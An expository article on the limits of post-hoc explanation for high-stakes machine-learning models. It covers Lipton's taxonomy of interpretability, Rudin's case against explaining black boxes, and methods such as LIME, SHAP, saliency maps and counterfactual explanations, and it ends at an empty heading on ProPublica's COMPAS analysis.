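# The limits of post-hoc explanation for high-stakes models: Lipton, Rudin and target leakage

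## Black-box models and explanations made after training

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces after training. Hospitals, lenders and courts use predictive models that the people affected often cannot inspect or understand. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to explain such models' predictions. These explanations are usually short, such as a statement that a patient's predicted risk is high mainly because of age and blood pressure. Researchers disagree about whether anyone should rely on them for serious decisions.

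Much of the skeptical case comes from two papers. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton argued that "interpretable" has several different meanings, and he distinguished seeing how a model works from receiving an explanation of it afterwards. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (preprint 2018, journal article 2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that post-hoc explanations are unreliable and that serious decisions call for models people can read directly.

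### Training, testing and high stakes

Most of these models come from supervised learning, in which a computer fits a formula to past cases with known outcomes. Each case has features, the recorded facts that go into the model (age, income, number of earlier arrests), and a label, the outcome the model should predict (repaid or defaulted, survived or died). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs come close to the labels. Developers usually measure accuracy on test data, a random portion of the cases held back from training, because a model can do well on its training cases simply by memorizing them.

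Lipton observes that a test score requires only predictions and labels. A developer can therefore compute one for any model, including one that nobody understands. A high score can mislead, however. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) deals with one cause, target leakage, in which a model's inputs include information about the outcome that would not be available when the decision is made.

A decision is high-stakes when a mistake can do lasting damage to someone's health, liberty or livelihood. Rudin's examples include prisoners wrongly denied parole, bail decisions that released dangerous people, and a commercial air-quality model that rated the air ideal for outdoor activity during the 2018 California wildfires, while residents were finding ash on their cars. Many demonstrations of explanation methods use tasks with much lower stakes, such as naming the animal in a photograph, and a method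 that works well enough for those tasks may be inadequate for parole decisions.

### Two senses of "black box"

Rudin uses "black box" for two things. One is a function too complicated for any person to comprehend. The standard example is a deep neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) puts the leading networks of the time at more than ten million parameters, and later ones are far larger.

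A black box can also be a function that its owner keeps secret. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions to estimate the chance that someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. Experts designed it by hand, without any standard machine learning algorithm, and Rudin judges from its documentation that people could understand it if the company published it. A model can be a black box in both senses, and she sees a commercial reason for many to be, since competitors can easily reverse-engineer a simple secret formula, which gives the owner an incentive to complicate it.

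An outside analyst knows which variables go into a complicated but open model and can run it on any input, but may not be able to run a secret model at all. Every method described below requires running the model on chosen inputs, and some also require its internal weights. For a secret model, the owner usually has to do this, and the person affected has to take the owner's explanation on trust.

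### How "explainable AI" became a field

Early AI systems reasoned by applying logical rules to readable symbols, so their builders could explain an output by printing the chain of inferences behind it. Machine learning replaced those rules with learned weights, which don't produce a readable chain of inferences.

The present field took its name and much of its shape from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), asked for techniques that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The user it had in mind was someone like an intelligence analyst, who receives a recommendation from an algorithm and must decide whether to pursue it. The call asserted an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability,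 a premise that Rudin rejects, and it sketched three strategies:

- deep explanation, which modifies neural networks so that they learn features people can recognize;
- interpretable models, which have a readable structure from the start;
- model induction, which experiments on any model from the outside and infers a simpler approximation of it.

DARPA used LIME, then only a few months old, to illustrate model induction. Work on the agency's explainable AI program began in May 2017 on a four-year schedule, with eleven teams building systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha write in their 2019 paper, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, that the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted systems that people could understand through effective explanations.

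In a recent position paper, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) credit the program with turning a scattered topic into a formal research enterprise, but object that it brought post-hoc methods into the mainstream and left inherently interpretable models as something of an afterthought. The program's call had listed both approaches.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). A model that is very complicated overall may still look roughly like a straight line close to one particular case, and LIME finds that line.

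1. Describe the case in parts that a person can recognize. For a text these are the words in it; for an image they are patches of similar neighboring pixels.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of the parts removed. (In an image, removed patches turn gray.)
3. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original case.
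5. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs, with the restriction that at most *K* parts may have a nonzero coefficient.

The surviving coefficients are the explanation. In symbols, if *f* is the black box, *g* the linear model, *z* an altered copy and *z′* the list of parts present in it, LIME chooses *g* to minimize

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right),$$

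subject to the limit of *K* coefficients. *D* is a measure of distance from the original case *x*, and the width σ settles how quickly the weight falls off. The user has to choose *K*, *D* and σ, and nothing in the black box dictates the choice.

Ribeiro and colleagues showed that an explanation can reveal a fault that a test score misses. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it scored 94% on held-out posts. LIME's explanations featured the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. When the researchers tested the classifier on web pages about the same two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%, not far above chance.

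They also tested whether people notice such faults. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to separate wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier at first. After they saw explanations that highlighted the snow, three did, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The study was small and had no comparison group, and the planted flaw was easy to see once highlighted. A subtle fault in a table of laboratory results would be much harder to notice.

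The method's inventors acknowledge two limits. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain the label, because the tone covers the whole image. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, no linear model will be faithful to it. The inventors suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result.

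### SHAP and the Shapley value

SHAP also scores every feature for its part in one prediction, but it derives the scores from a rule for dividing credit. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) takes the rule from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

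Suppose that somebody knows only some of the features of the case, a set *S* known as a coalition. The coalition's value *v(S)* is the average output of the model given those known features. Learning one more feature, *i*, moves the average from *v(S)* to *v(S ∪ {i})*. The size of the move depends on what was known before, so the Shapley value averages it over every order in which the features could come to light:

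$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *M* features, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. Along any one ordering the moves lead from the average prediction to the actual one, and therefore the scores always satisfy

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

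For example, suppose a model has two features, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. The case to explain is (1, 1).

| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.25 |
| first only | 0.5 |
| second only | 0.5 |
| both | 1 |

In half of the orderings the first feature comes first and raises the average from 0.25 to 0.5. In the other half it comes second and raises it from 0.5 to 1. Its score is therefore

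$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0.5-0.25)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0.375.$$

By symmetry the second feature also receives 0.375. The total is 0.75, which is the prediction of 1 minus the average of 0.25.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, tested the same rule on 34 people using a medical story. A patient with both fever and cough had a risk of 80, the average risk was 20, and participants had to divide the 60-point difference between the two symptoms. Most often they split it evenly, as SHAP does. This is unsurprising, because the symptoms have identical roles in the story.

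The stronger argument for SHAP is a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee require that the scores add up as above, that absent features score zero, and that a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They show that, given a fixed way of handling features outside the coalition, only the Shapley formula meets all three requirements.

The definition of SHAP values uses the model's average output *given* the known features. This is hard to estimate, so a common shortcut fills in the unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones. Take a model that outputs its first feature and ignores its second, on data where the two are always equal and each value occurs half the time. For the case (1, 1), the definition gives each feature 0.25, even though the model never uses the second. The shortcut gives 0.5 and 0, which matches the model's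 formula, but it requires running the model on inputs such as (0, 1) that never occur. Medical and financial records are full of correlated features, so two analysts can both report "SHAP values" for the same prediction and disagree because one followed the definition and the other used the shortcut.

Shapley values are also slow to compute exactly, because a model with 30 features has more than a billion coalitions. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose approximation, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with the altered copies weighted differently, so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values. LIME's own weights are rules of thumb and don't produce Shapley values. For models built from decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues found an algorithm that computes the values quickly without going through every coalition.

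### Saliency maps

The most familiar explanation for images is a saliency map, a picture in which the brightest pixels are those with the most influence on the model's score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel counts. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but close to a given image *I*₀, a linear function approximates its score *S* for a class. The weights of that function are the derivatives of *S* with respect to the pixels.

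To make the map, one picks a class and computes these derivatives by backpropagation, the technique that also supplies derivatives with respect to the weights during training. Each pixel has three derivatives, one per color channel *c*, and the map keeps the largest in absolute value:

$$M_{ij}=\max_{c}\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial I_{ijc}}\right|_{I_0}$$

One backward pass through the network is enough, against thousands of runs for LIME, but the procedure needs access to the network's weights.

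Simonyan and colleagues entered a system based on these maps in a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs. Its error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had been trained without any information about object positions. The bright pixels therefore do tend to fall on the object. This gives only limited support for an explanation, because a map can highlight a dog without showing how the network used the dog's pixels.

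A derivative also describes only very small changes. Suppose the two-feature rule from the SHAP example outputs 1 whenever both inputs exceed 0.5. At (1, 1), both derivatives are zero because a tiny change in either input doesn't change the output, even though the output depends on both inputs.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would have altered the model's result, without describing how the model works. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that she would have received it with an income of £45,000. They proposed that a company could give people such explanations without disclosing its algorithm.

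The calculation is a search for the nearest input *x′* that produces a desired output *y′*:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and the second penalizes distance from the real case *x*. The procedure raises λ in steps until the output is close enough to *y′*. The recommended distance *d* divides the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data, then adds up the results. This tends to give easy-to-read answers that alter only one or two features.

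The choice of distance measure can change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict first-year law school grades from a student's earlier grade average, entrance test score and race, then searched for changes that would bring each student to an average prediction. One black student had a grade average of 3.3 and a test score of 28.0. Under plain squared distance, the student would have to be white, with a test score of 28.9 and a grade average of 5.3, which is off the usual four-point scale. Under the recommended distance, the student would still have to be white, but with an unchanged grade average and a test score of 33.5. Until the researchers restricted race to its two recorded values, the search also returned meaningless fractions and negative numbers for it.

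Even after a distance measure is chosen, one decision usually has several counterfactuals, and Wachter and colleagues suggest offering a varied set. Rudin objects that applicants need the one that is easiest for them to act on. A lender does not know whether an applicant would find it easier to pay off debt or to get a better job, and the applicant may not know until she tries.

The method also treats features as if they could change separately. In a second example, a network scored the risk of diabetes, and one woman's counterfactual changed only her insulin level. The authors accept that this assumption is naive but argue that an accurate causal model of such measurements would be very hard to build and to explain to a layperson.

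In the law school results, the recommended counterfactuals for black students changed race, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on it. The same network scored the white students, but race never appeared in their counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues warn that such an omission does not show that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

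## What "interpretable" can mean: Lipton's analysis

Lipton observed in 2016 that many papers called a model interpretable without defining the word. Either everyone agreed on a meaning that nobody had written down, he reasoned, or there was no agreed meaning and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". His reading of the literature suggested the latter, with researchers using one word for several distinct ideas. He had already made part of this argument in *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (KDnuggets, 2015), which questioned whether large linear classifiers are easier to interpret than neural networks.

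### Why people ask for interpretability

Lipton infers that people who still want an interpretation when they have a model's test score must care about something the score leaves out. A company that automates hiring wants productive employees, but it also wants its decisions to be ethical and legal, and nobody knows how to write ethics as a formula for a computer to maximize. Medical researchers want to know what causes a disease, but a model is trained only to reduce prediction error, which it can do using correlations that aren't causal.

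He finds five aims behind the demand: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions.

Trust is the vaguest of these goals. If it means confidence that a model predicts accurately, a good test score is enough and interpretability adds nothing. It may only mean that people feel more at ease with a model they understand. It can also mean confidence that the model will serve the real objective. A crime-forecasting model may be accurate by the usual measures yet reproduce racial bias in the police records and keep directing officers to neighborhoods already over-policed. Trust can also mean willingness to hand over control, and that depends on which cases the model gets wrong. A human supervisor adds little if the model fails only on cases that people also get wrong, but is still useful if it fails on cases that people find easy, even when the model is more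 accurate overall.

Researchers who care about causality hope a model will suggest hypotheses about the world. For example, a simple regression can reveal a strong association between smoking and lung cancer. It can't rule out an unobserved cause of both, so scientists still have to test by other means whether smoking causes cancer.

Transferability is a model's ability to keep working when conditions change. Test data held out at random resemble the training data more closely than real-world data will. In the revised version of his paper, Lipton imagines photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier could learn to call every orange object a basketball and still do well on held-out photographs. Using a model can also change the conditions that made it accurate, as in a well-known example involving pneumonia patients with asthma.

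Informativeness matters when a person makes the final decision. Lipton compares the model to an adviser whose student asks where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, the student can't combine the advice with what she already knows. A diagnostic model could help a doctor more by showing similar past cases, even if the doctor learned nothing about how the model works.

The last aim is fair and ethical decisions, because a model's accuracy gives little assurance that it does not discriminate. Lipton adds that people need to be able to contest a decision, so an explanation should contain claims that they could disprove, and there should be a way to change the decision if they do. He found that little published work addressed this.

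Credit scoring shows that two of these aims, fairness and transferability, can conflict, although Lipton discusses the case only under transferability. The American company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression, a linear method for yes-or-no outcomes, and gives interpretability as a reason. One feature is the debt ratio. Suppose a borrower owes $3,000 against a credit limit of $5,000, a ratio of 60%. If she requests and gets a $10,000 limit, the ratio falls to 30% and her score improves, but she is no better able to repay. Telling borrowers how the score works serves fairness by helping them contest a refusal. But it also helps them raise their scores without becoming safer borrowers, and the score then predicts repayment less well.

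### Three levels of transparency

Lipton uses "transparency" for seeing how a model works, as opposed to receiving an explanation afterwards, and he distinguishes three levels of it.

*Simulatability* applies to the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is subjective, but human abilities don't vary enough to make a model with a million steps simulatable.

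*Decomposability* requires each part of a model (every input, parameter and calculation) to have an intuitive meaning. For example, one branch of a decision tree might contain all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A model whose inputs are anonymous or heavily processed fails this requirement, even if its formula is simple.

*Algorithmic transparency* applies to the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove under standard conditions that training reaches a single best solution, even on a new dataset. Deep learning has no comparable guarantee.

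The same models can rank differently at different levels, as with a linear model with 10,000 features, a fully branched decision tree 20 yes-or-no questions deep, and a neural network with five inputs, three hidden units and one output.

| | Large linear model | Deep decision tree | Compact neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Poor: up to 10,000 multiplications per prediction | Mixed: 20 questions per prediction, but more than a million end points | Good: 18 multiplications per prediction |
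| Decomposability | Good if the features are meaningful | Good if the features are meaningful | Poor: the hidden units usually have no plain meaning |
| Algorithmic transparency | Good: one best solution | Mixed: a clear procedure, but no guarantee of the best tree | Poor: no guarantee of the best solution |

The tree's result for simulatability is mixed because Lipton distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. Someone can easily follow a single patient down the tree without knowing what it predicts for other patients. People can also understand how an algorithm builds a decision tree, as Beisbart and Räz (2022) note in *Philosophy of science at sea*. The usual algorithm picks the most useful question at each step and never reconsiders it. This procedure is easy to follow but may miss a better tree.

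The small network is therefore more simulatable than two kinds of model that people routinely call interpretable. Lipton concludes that no family of models is inherently interpretable, because size matters too. A linear model with five familiar features still does well on all three levels.

### A coefficient that changes sign

Even a small, decomposable model can mislead its readers. Lipton points out that in a linear model of flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that older people are more vulnerable to flu and also more likely to get vaccinated:

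| | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 800 people, 16% catch flu | 200 people, 20% catch flu |
| Younger | 200 people, 2% catch flu | 800 people, 6% catch flu |

In both age groups, vaccination goes with a risk 4 percentage points lower. But most of the vaccinated people are older, so 13.2% of all vaccinated people catch flu, against 8.8% of the unvaccinated. Let *v* be 1 for a vaccinated person and *a* be 1 for an older person, and 0 otherwise. A linear model without age, fitted to these data, is

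$$\text{risk}=0.088+0.044\,v,$$

and a linear model with age is

$$\text{risk}=0.06-0.04\,v+0.14\,a.$$

Both formulas are easy to read, and each exactly describes what its own model computes. But a reader who took the first as a statement about vaccines would conclude that they cause flu. Transparency lets readers see how a model calculates its output, but answering a causal question about the world requires knowing what the developer left out.

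### Four kinds of post-hoc explanation

Lipton sorts post-hoc explanations into text, visualization, local explanations and explanation by example.

Text explanations put a model's behavior into words. In work by Krening and colleagues, one model chose the moves in a game and a second turned that model's internal state into a description of its strategy. The researchers trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given. Lipton notes that the second model's sentences might therefore sound right without describing what the first model was doing. In the revised paper, Lipton complains that researchers had avoided defining what makes such an explanation correct, sometimes by just asking people which one they preferred.

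Visualizations are pictures of what a model has learned. One technique plots each case as a dot and places dots close together when the network represents their cases similarly. In another, researchers alter an image so that chosen units in the network respond more strongly. When Mordvintsev and colleagues did this, dog faces appeared across the picture, probably because the training images had included many animals. The faces are a useful clue about the training data, but Lipton sees no rigorous standard of correctness for visualizations either.

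Local explanations, such as saliency maps, LIME, SHAP scores and counterfactuals, cover a single prediction. Lipton warns that moving one pixel may produce a very different saliency map. He also doubts the value of LIME for neural networks, because one can compute their derivatives directly and it is unclear what LIME provides beyond a noisy estimate of them.

To explain a prediction by example, the developer finds the past cases closest to the new one in the network's internal representation. A doctor might learn that the model classified a tumor as malignant because it resembled certain earlier tumors. Doctors already reason from case studies, so the format is familiar. But a list of similar cases doesn't show which features made them similar.

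### Lipton's conclusions

Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep neural networks. They have the advantage in algorithmic transparency, but they lose simulatability when they have too many features and decomposability when the features are heavily processed. They often need that processing to compete. In a comparison on clinical records by Lipton, Kale and Wetzel, linear models came close to the accuracy of neural networks only with elaborate hand-built features, while the networks could use the measurements almost as recorded. Lipton grants that linear models have a better track record in studying the natural world, though he knows of no theoretical reason for it.

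Anyone who calls a model interpretable should therefore say which sense they mean. A developer can demonstrate transparency directly. For a post-hoc explanation, the developer should state its purpose and give evidence that it achieves that purpose.

Lipton also warns that transparency may conflict with other goals. A hospital that uses a simple model to win its doctors' trust might treat patients worse than it could with a more accurate one. He wants anyone who gives up predictive power to have a better reason than an institution's prejudice against new methods. His warning depends on the assumption that more accurate predictions lead to better care. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard dispute this in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (2022), arguing that the benefit to patients depends on how doctors and patients respond to a prediction, and that a less accurate model could sometimes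 do more good because people understand it.

Lipton's best-known warning is that explanations can be plausible but misleading. If developers tune explanations until users are satisfied, the results may please people but misdescribe the model, intentionally or not. People also give misleading explanations of their own decisions. Admissions officers, for example, have cited "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason was an applicant's race or gender.

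Still, Lipton does not reject post-hoc explanation. It can give users helpful information without revealing a mechanism, and because it comes after training, the developer doesn't have to sacrifice accuracy for it. Humans are also interpretable only in this sense. Nobody can trace a decision through a doctor's brain, yet people ask doctors for reasons and find the answers useful. Lipton (2017) adds in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* that people who claim humans can't explain their actions never live by that belief, because they keep asking others for explanations.

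John Zerilli argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that explainable AI is broadly right to put intelligibility ahead of completeness, even when the resulting explanation isn't fully faithful to the network's computation. That may be reasonable for a user who wants a rough idea of a system, but it is harder to accept for someone who has been refused parole and can't tell whether the missing part would have helped her appeal.

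### How to test a claim of interpretability

Lipton asked for evidence but did not specify what kind. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed a system for collecting it. They define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", and they trace the need for it to incompleteness in how people specify a problem. This is close to Lipton's diagnosis, but they distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. The error in a missile's estimated position is a case of uncertainty, which an engineer can quantify, while the fairness of a credit model is a case of incompleteness, because nobody can list in advance every way the model might be unfair. They see no need for explanations where mistakes have little consequence or where long experience has shown that a system works, and their examples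 include sorting mail by postal code and avoiding aircraft collisions.

At the time, researchers mostly did one of two things. They showed that a system was useful and inferred that people must be able to interpret it, or they declared a family of models interpretable and optimized within it. Doshi-Velez and Kim set out three levels of evaluation instead:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real users and real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses. The outcome is performance on the task, and explanations written by people provide a baseline.
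- Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that laypeople can do. Participants might predict a model's output from an explanation and an input, or work out what change to the input would alter the output.
- Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. The researcher measures a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of features in a model.

The tasks in which participants predict an output make Lipton's simulatability measurable. But Doshi-Velez and Kim also list a human-grounded test in which people choose the better of two explanations. People could choose an explanation that is convincing but false, which is the problem Lipton warned about. Counting features is easy, but the count means little until experiments have shown that people understand models with fewer features better. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept this, and recommend such measures mainly for kinds of model that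 have already passed tests with people.

They also imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. Patterns in the table could show which tasks call for similar explanations. They acknowledged that the table would be expensive to build, since every cell requires an experiment in a real application. Their more practical rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. A researcher who says an explanation helps doctors should test it with doctors, or at least on a closely related task.

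### Whether the concept is worth keeping

The philosopher Maya Krishnan comes close to saying that people should stop asking for "interpretability", given how many things the word stands for. In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that the term has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property captures it. She also argues that, however the term is defined, people want interpretability mostly for the sake of something else, such as justified or non-discriminatory decisions, and there may be other ways to get those. Calling the difficulty a "black box problem" treats the lack of one possible solution as the problem itself. For example, an auditor who suspects that a lender discriminates can compare its refusals and errors across racial groups without any explanation of the model.

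Krishnan also separates causes from justifications. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparison with a person who is asked for the reason behind an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. The description could be entirely true and still fail to justify the answer, as could a complete record of a network's arithmetic. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *All you need is…. justification*, where they argue that fairness, trust and the ability to contest decisions depend less on seeing how an algorithm works than on understanding why its decision is correct.

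Krishnan says that she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability, and her critics think it is worth repairing. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, reply that the existence of other solutions is no reason to stop defining interpretability. On their account, neural networks are already explainable, because a more complicated explanation is still an explanation, even if people understand it less well. They define interpreting as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Beisbart and Räz find this distinction between explaining and interpreting artificial, since researchers who try to interpret a network usually have no explanation to start from. They prefer to define both explainability and interpretability in terms of understanding, as does Fleisher in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*.

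Beisbart and Räz respond to Krishnan's second argument by suggesting that interpretability may be like money, which is useful for many ends. The comparison works better for troubleshooting than for proving a particular point. Someone who doesn't know what is wrong with a model can't choose the right statistical test in advance, and an explanation may turn up a fault that nobody was looking for, as LIME did with the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier. When the question is already specific, as in the auditor's case, Krishnan's advice to pursue the goal directly is sound. Lipton's analysis also weakens the comparison, because it suggests that a kind of interpretability that serves one aim may be useless for another, whereas sellers all accept the same currency.

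### The field ten years later

Lipton based his diagnosis on selected papers he had read and did not count how many defined their terms. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) provide figures in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They argue that researchers keep inventing explanation methods before settling what the methods are for. Rudin is one of the ten authors.

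They collected papers from two recent editions each of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. A keyword search of the abstracts and screening with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, left 617 papers about explaining or interpreting models. They then used the model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. By this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% contained a formal definition of interpretability or explainability, and 11% included a user study. Fifty-six percent claimed to test faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the model computes.

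These percentages are approximate. The researchers checked 25 randomly chosen answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Errors matter most for rare features. If the model wrongly answered yes for even a few papers in a hundred, the true share with a definition would be well below 11%. Smaller samples from a computer vision conference and a language processing conference gave similar results for definitions (0% and 4%), but user studies were more common there (19% and 20%).

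Lipton's complaint about the shortage of definitions also applies to research on models that are interpretable by construction, the kind Rudin prefers. The language model classified about half of the 617 papers as mainly about such models, and only a quarter as mainly about post-hoc explanations of black boxes.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 43 people who had worked with explanations or interpretable models. Nine had used only interpretable models, and the main results cover the other 34. About 71% of these worked in universities. The same share had used feature attribution, which scores each input for its part in a prediction, and they named 16 different techniques for it. Asked why they had chosen their method, 53% cited ease of use or good documentation and 47% its popularity, while 29% cited rigorous research. They could give more than one answer to this question and to the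 next, which asked how they had checked that the explanations were correct:

| Check | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| Comparison with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Sanity checks suited to the problem | 38.2% |
| A quantitative measure | 35.3% |
| A user study | 11.8% |
| None, but the explanations matched expectations | 14.7% |
| None, and unsure whether they were correct | 8.8% |

The last two rows make up the 23.5% who, in the authors' summary, either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. These eight people are too few to reliably estimate how common this habit is. The most popular check, comparison with expert knowledge, is also a weak test of faithfulness, because an expert will approve an explanation that gives a sensible medical cause even if the model relied on a spurious clue instead.

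Even so, 44% of the 34 said that explanations had helped them significantly, and another 32% said moderately. The same share, 44%, said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The authors caution that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found data scientists enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Seven of the nine people who used only interpretable models reported significant help. Their explanations were faithful because the model was its own explanation, but three said they did not know how to check explanation quality, and three had trouble explaining the results to end users.

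The position paper treats faithfulness as usually necessary but not sufficient. For example, a saliency map may correctly mark a breast lesion that the radiologist has already found, and so add nothing to the diagnosis. The paper argues that researchers should state who an explanation is for and what that person should be able to do with it, and then test whether they can do it. It favors interpretable models where they are feasible, but accepts that nobody knows how to build them for many modern systems, including large language models, and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

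## Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin's central objection to post-hoc explanation does not depend on the faults of any one method. Rudin defines an explanation as a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of a black box's behavior, and she argues that such explanations "must be wrong". Her reasoning runs as follows:

1. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be equal to it, and nobody would need the black box any longer.
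2. Any explanation that people use alongside a black box is therefore inaccurate for some cases.
3. The people who receive explanations can't tell which ones are inaccurate.
4. When the stakes are high, they therefore have no good reason to trust either the explanation or the black box.

Rudin concludes that developers should build models that people can read directly, because such a model is its own explanation. Her argument is stronger against some kinds of explanation than others, and her critics disagree about what is wrong with it.

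### Whether an explanation has to be wrong

A perfect surrogate model would make the black box redundant. If a short decision tree gave the same output as a neural network for every possible patient, a hospital could use the tree instead.

Many explanations are meant to do much less than this. The bank's counterfactual about an income of £45,000, for instance, describes only the model's output for one alternative input. The bank can run the model on that input, and if the model approves the loan, the statement is exactly true, even though it leaves out almost everything about the model. A partial explanation can therefore be faithful without being a copy, provided that it answers a limited question.

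Rudin replies that a true explanation may omit so much that it makes no sense. A saliency map, for example, highlights the pixels a network used but leaves out how it used them. She prints two maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Researchers usually show only the map for the correct label. Rudin considers this misleading, because the map could look just as convincing if the network were always wrong. Still, a map might be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the network used the snow behind the dog.

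Other critics accept that explanations are partly false but deny that this makes them useless. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, quote the philosopher Andrés Páez, who points out that models and idealizations help scientists understand phenomena even though they are literally false. Fleisher defends explainable AI on similar grounds. Sullivan, another philosopher, also appeals to idealization, but she compares neural networks themselves to highly idealized scientific models, as Oh and Jin (2026) report in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. She is defending the use of a network to learn about the world, and her argument doesn't show that a second model describes the network well.

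The comparison with science also has a limit. A physicist who ignores air resistance knows what she has left out and can estimate how much it matters for a falling stone, whereas someone who receives a LIME explanation of a medical risk score usually has no estimate of how much its omissions matter. An idealized explanation is safest when its users know where it fails, and Rudin says they don't know this.

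### What 90% agreement measures

Rudin asks readers to imagine an explanation model that agrees with a black box 90% of the time. She argues that a tenth of its explanations would be wrong, so nobody could trust any of them. Her argument assumes that when the two models give the same output, they do so for the same reasons, which may not be true.

Disagreements between the explanation model's output and the black box's are easy to find. If the black box rates a defendant high-risk and the explanation model rates her low-risk, anyone who sees both results knows to discard the explanation. Rudin's claim that users can't tell which explanations have failed is wrong for errors of this kind.

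Errors in the reasons are harder to detect, and the 90% figure doesn't limit how common they are. Rudin imagines a black box that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Because both are correlated with race, an explanation model could match most of its predictions with the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." The stated reason would be false every time, even when the predictions matched. A rule can also reach high agreement without explaining anything. If a black box rates nine people in ten low-risk, a rule that rates everybody low-risk agrees with it 90% of the time. Conversely, an explanation model that uses the right features with slightly rounded weights might disagree about a few borderline cases but still give broadly correct reasons.

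The objection about reasons is therefore stronger. Rudin suggests that researchers call these approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations. Her main evidence that the difference matters is the dispute over COMPAS, the secret score that American courts use to predict rearrest.

### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

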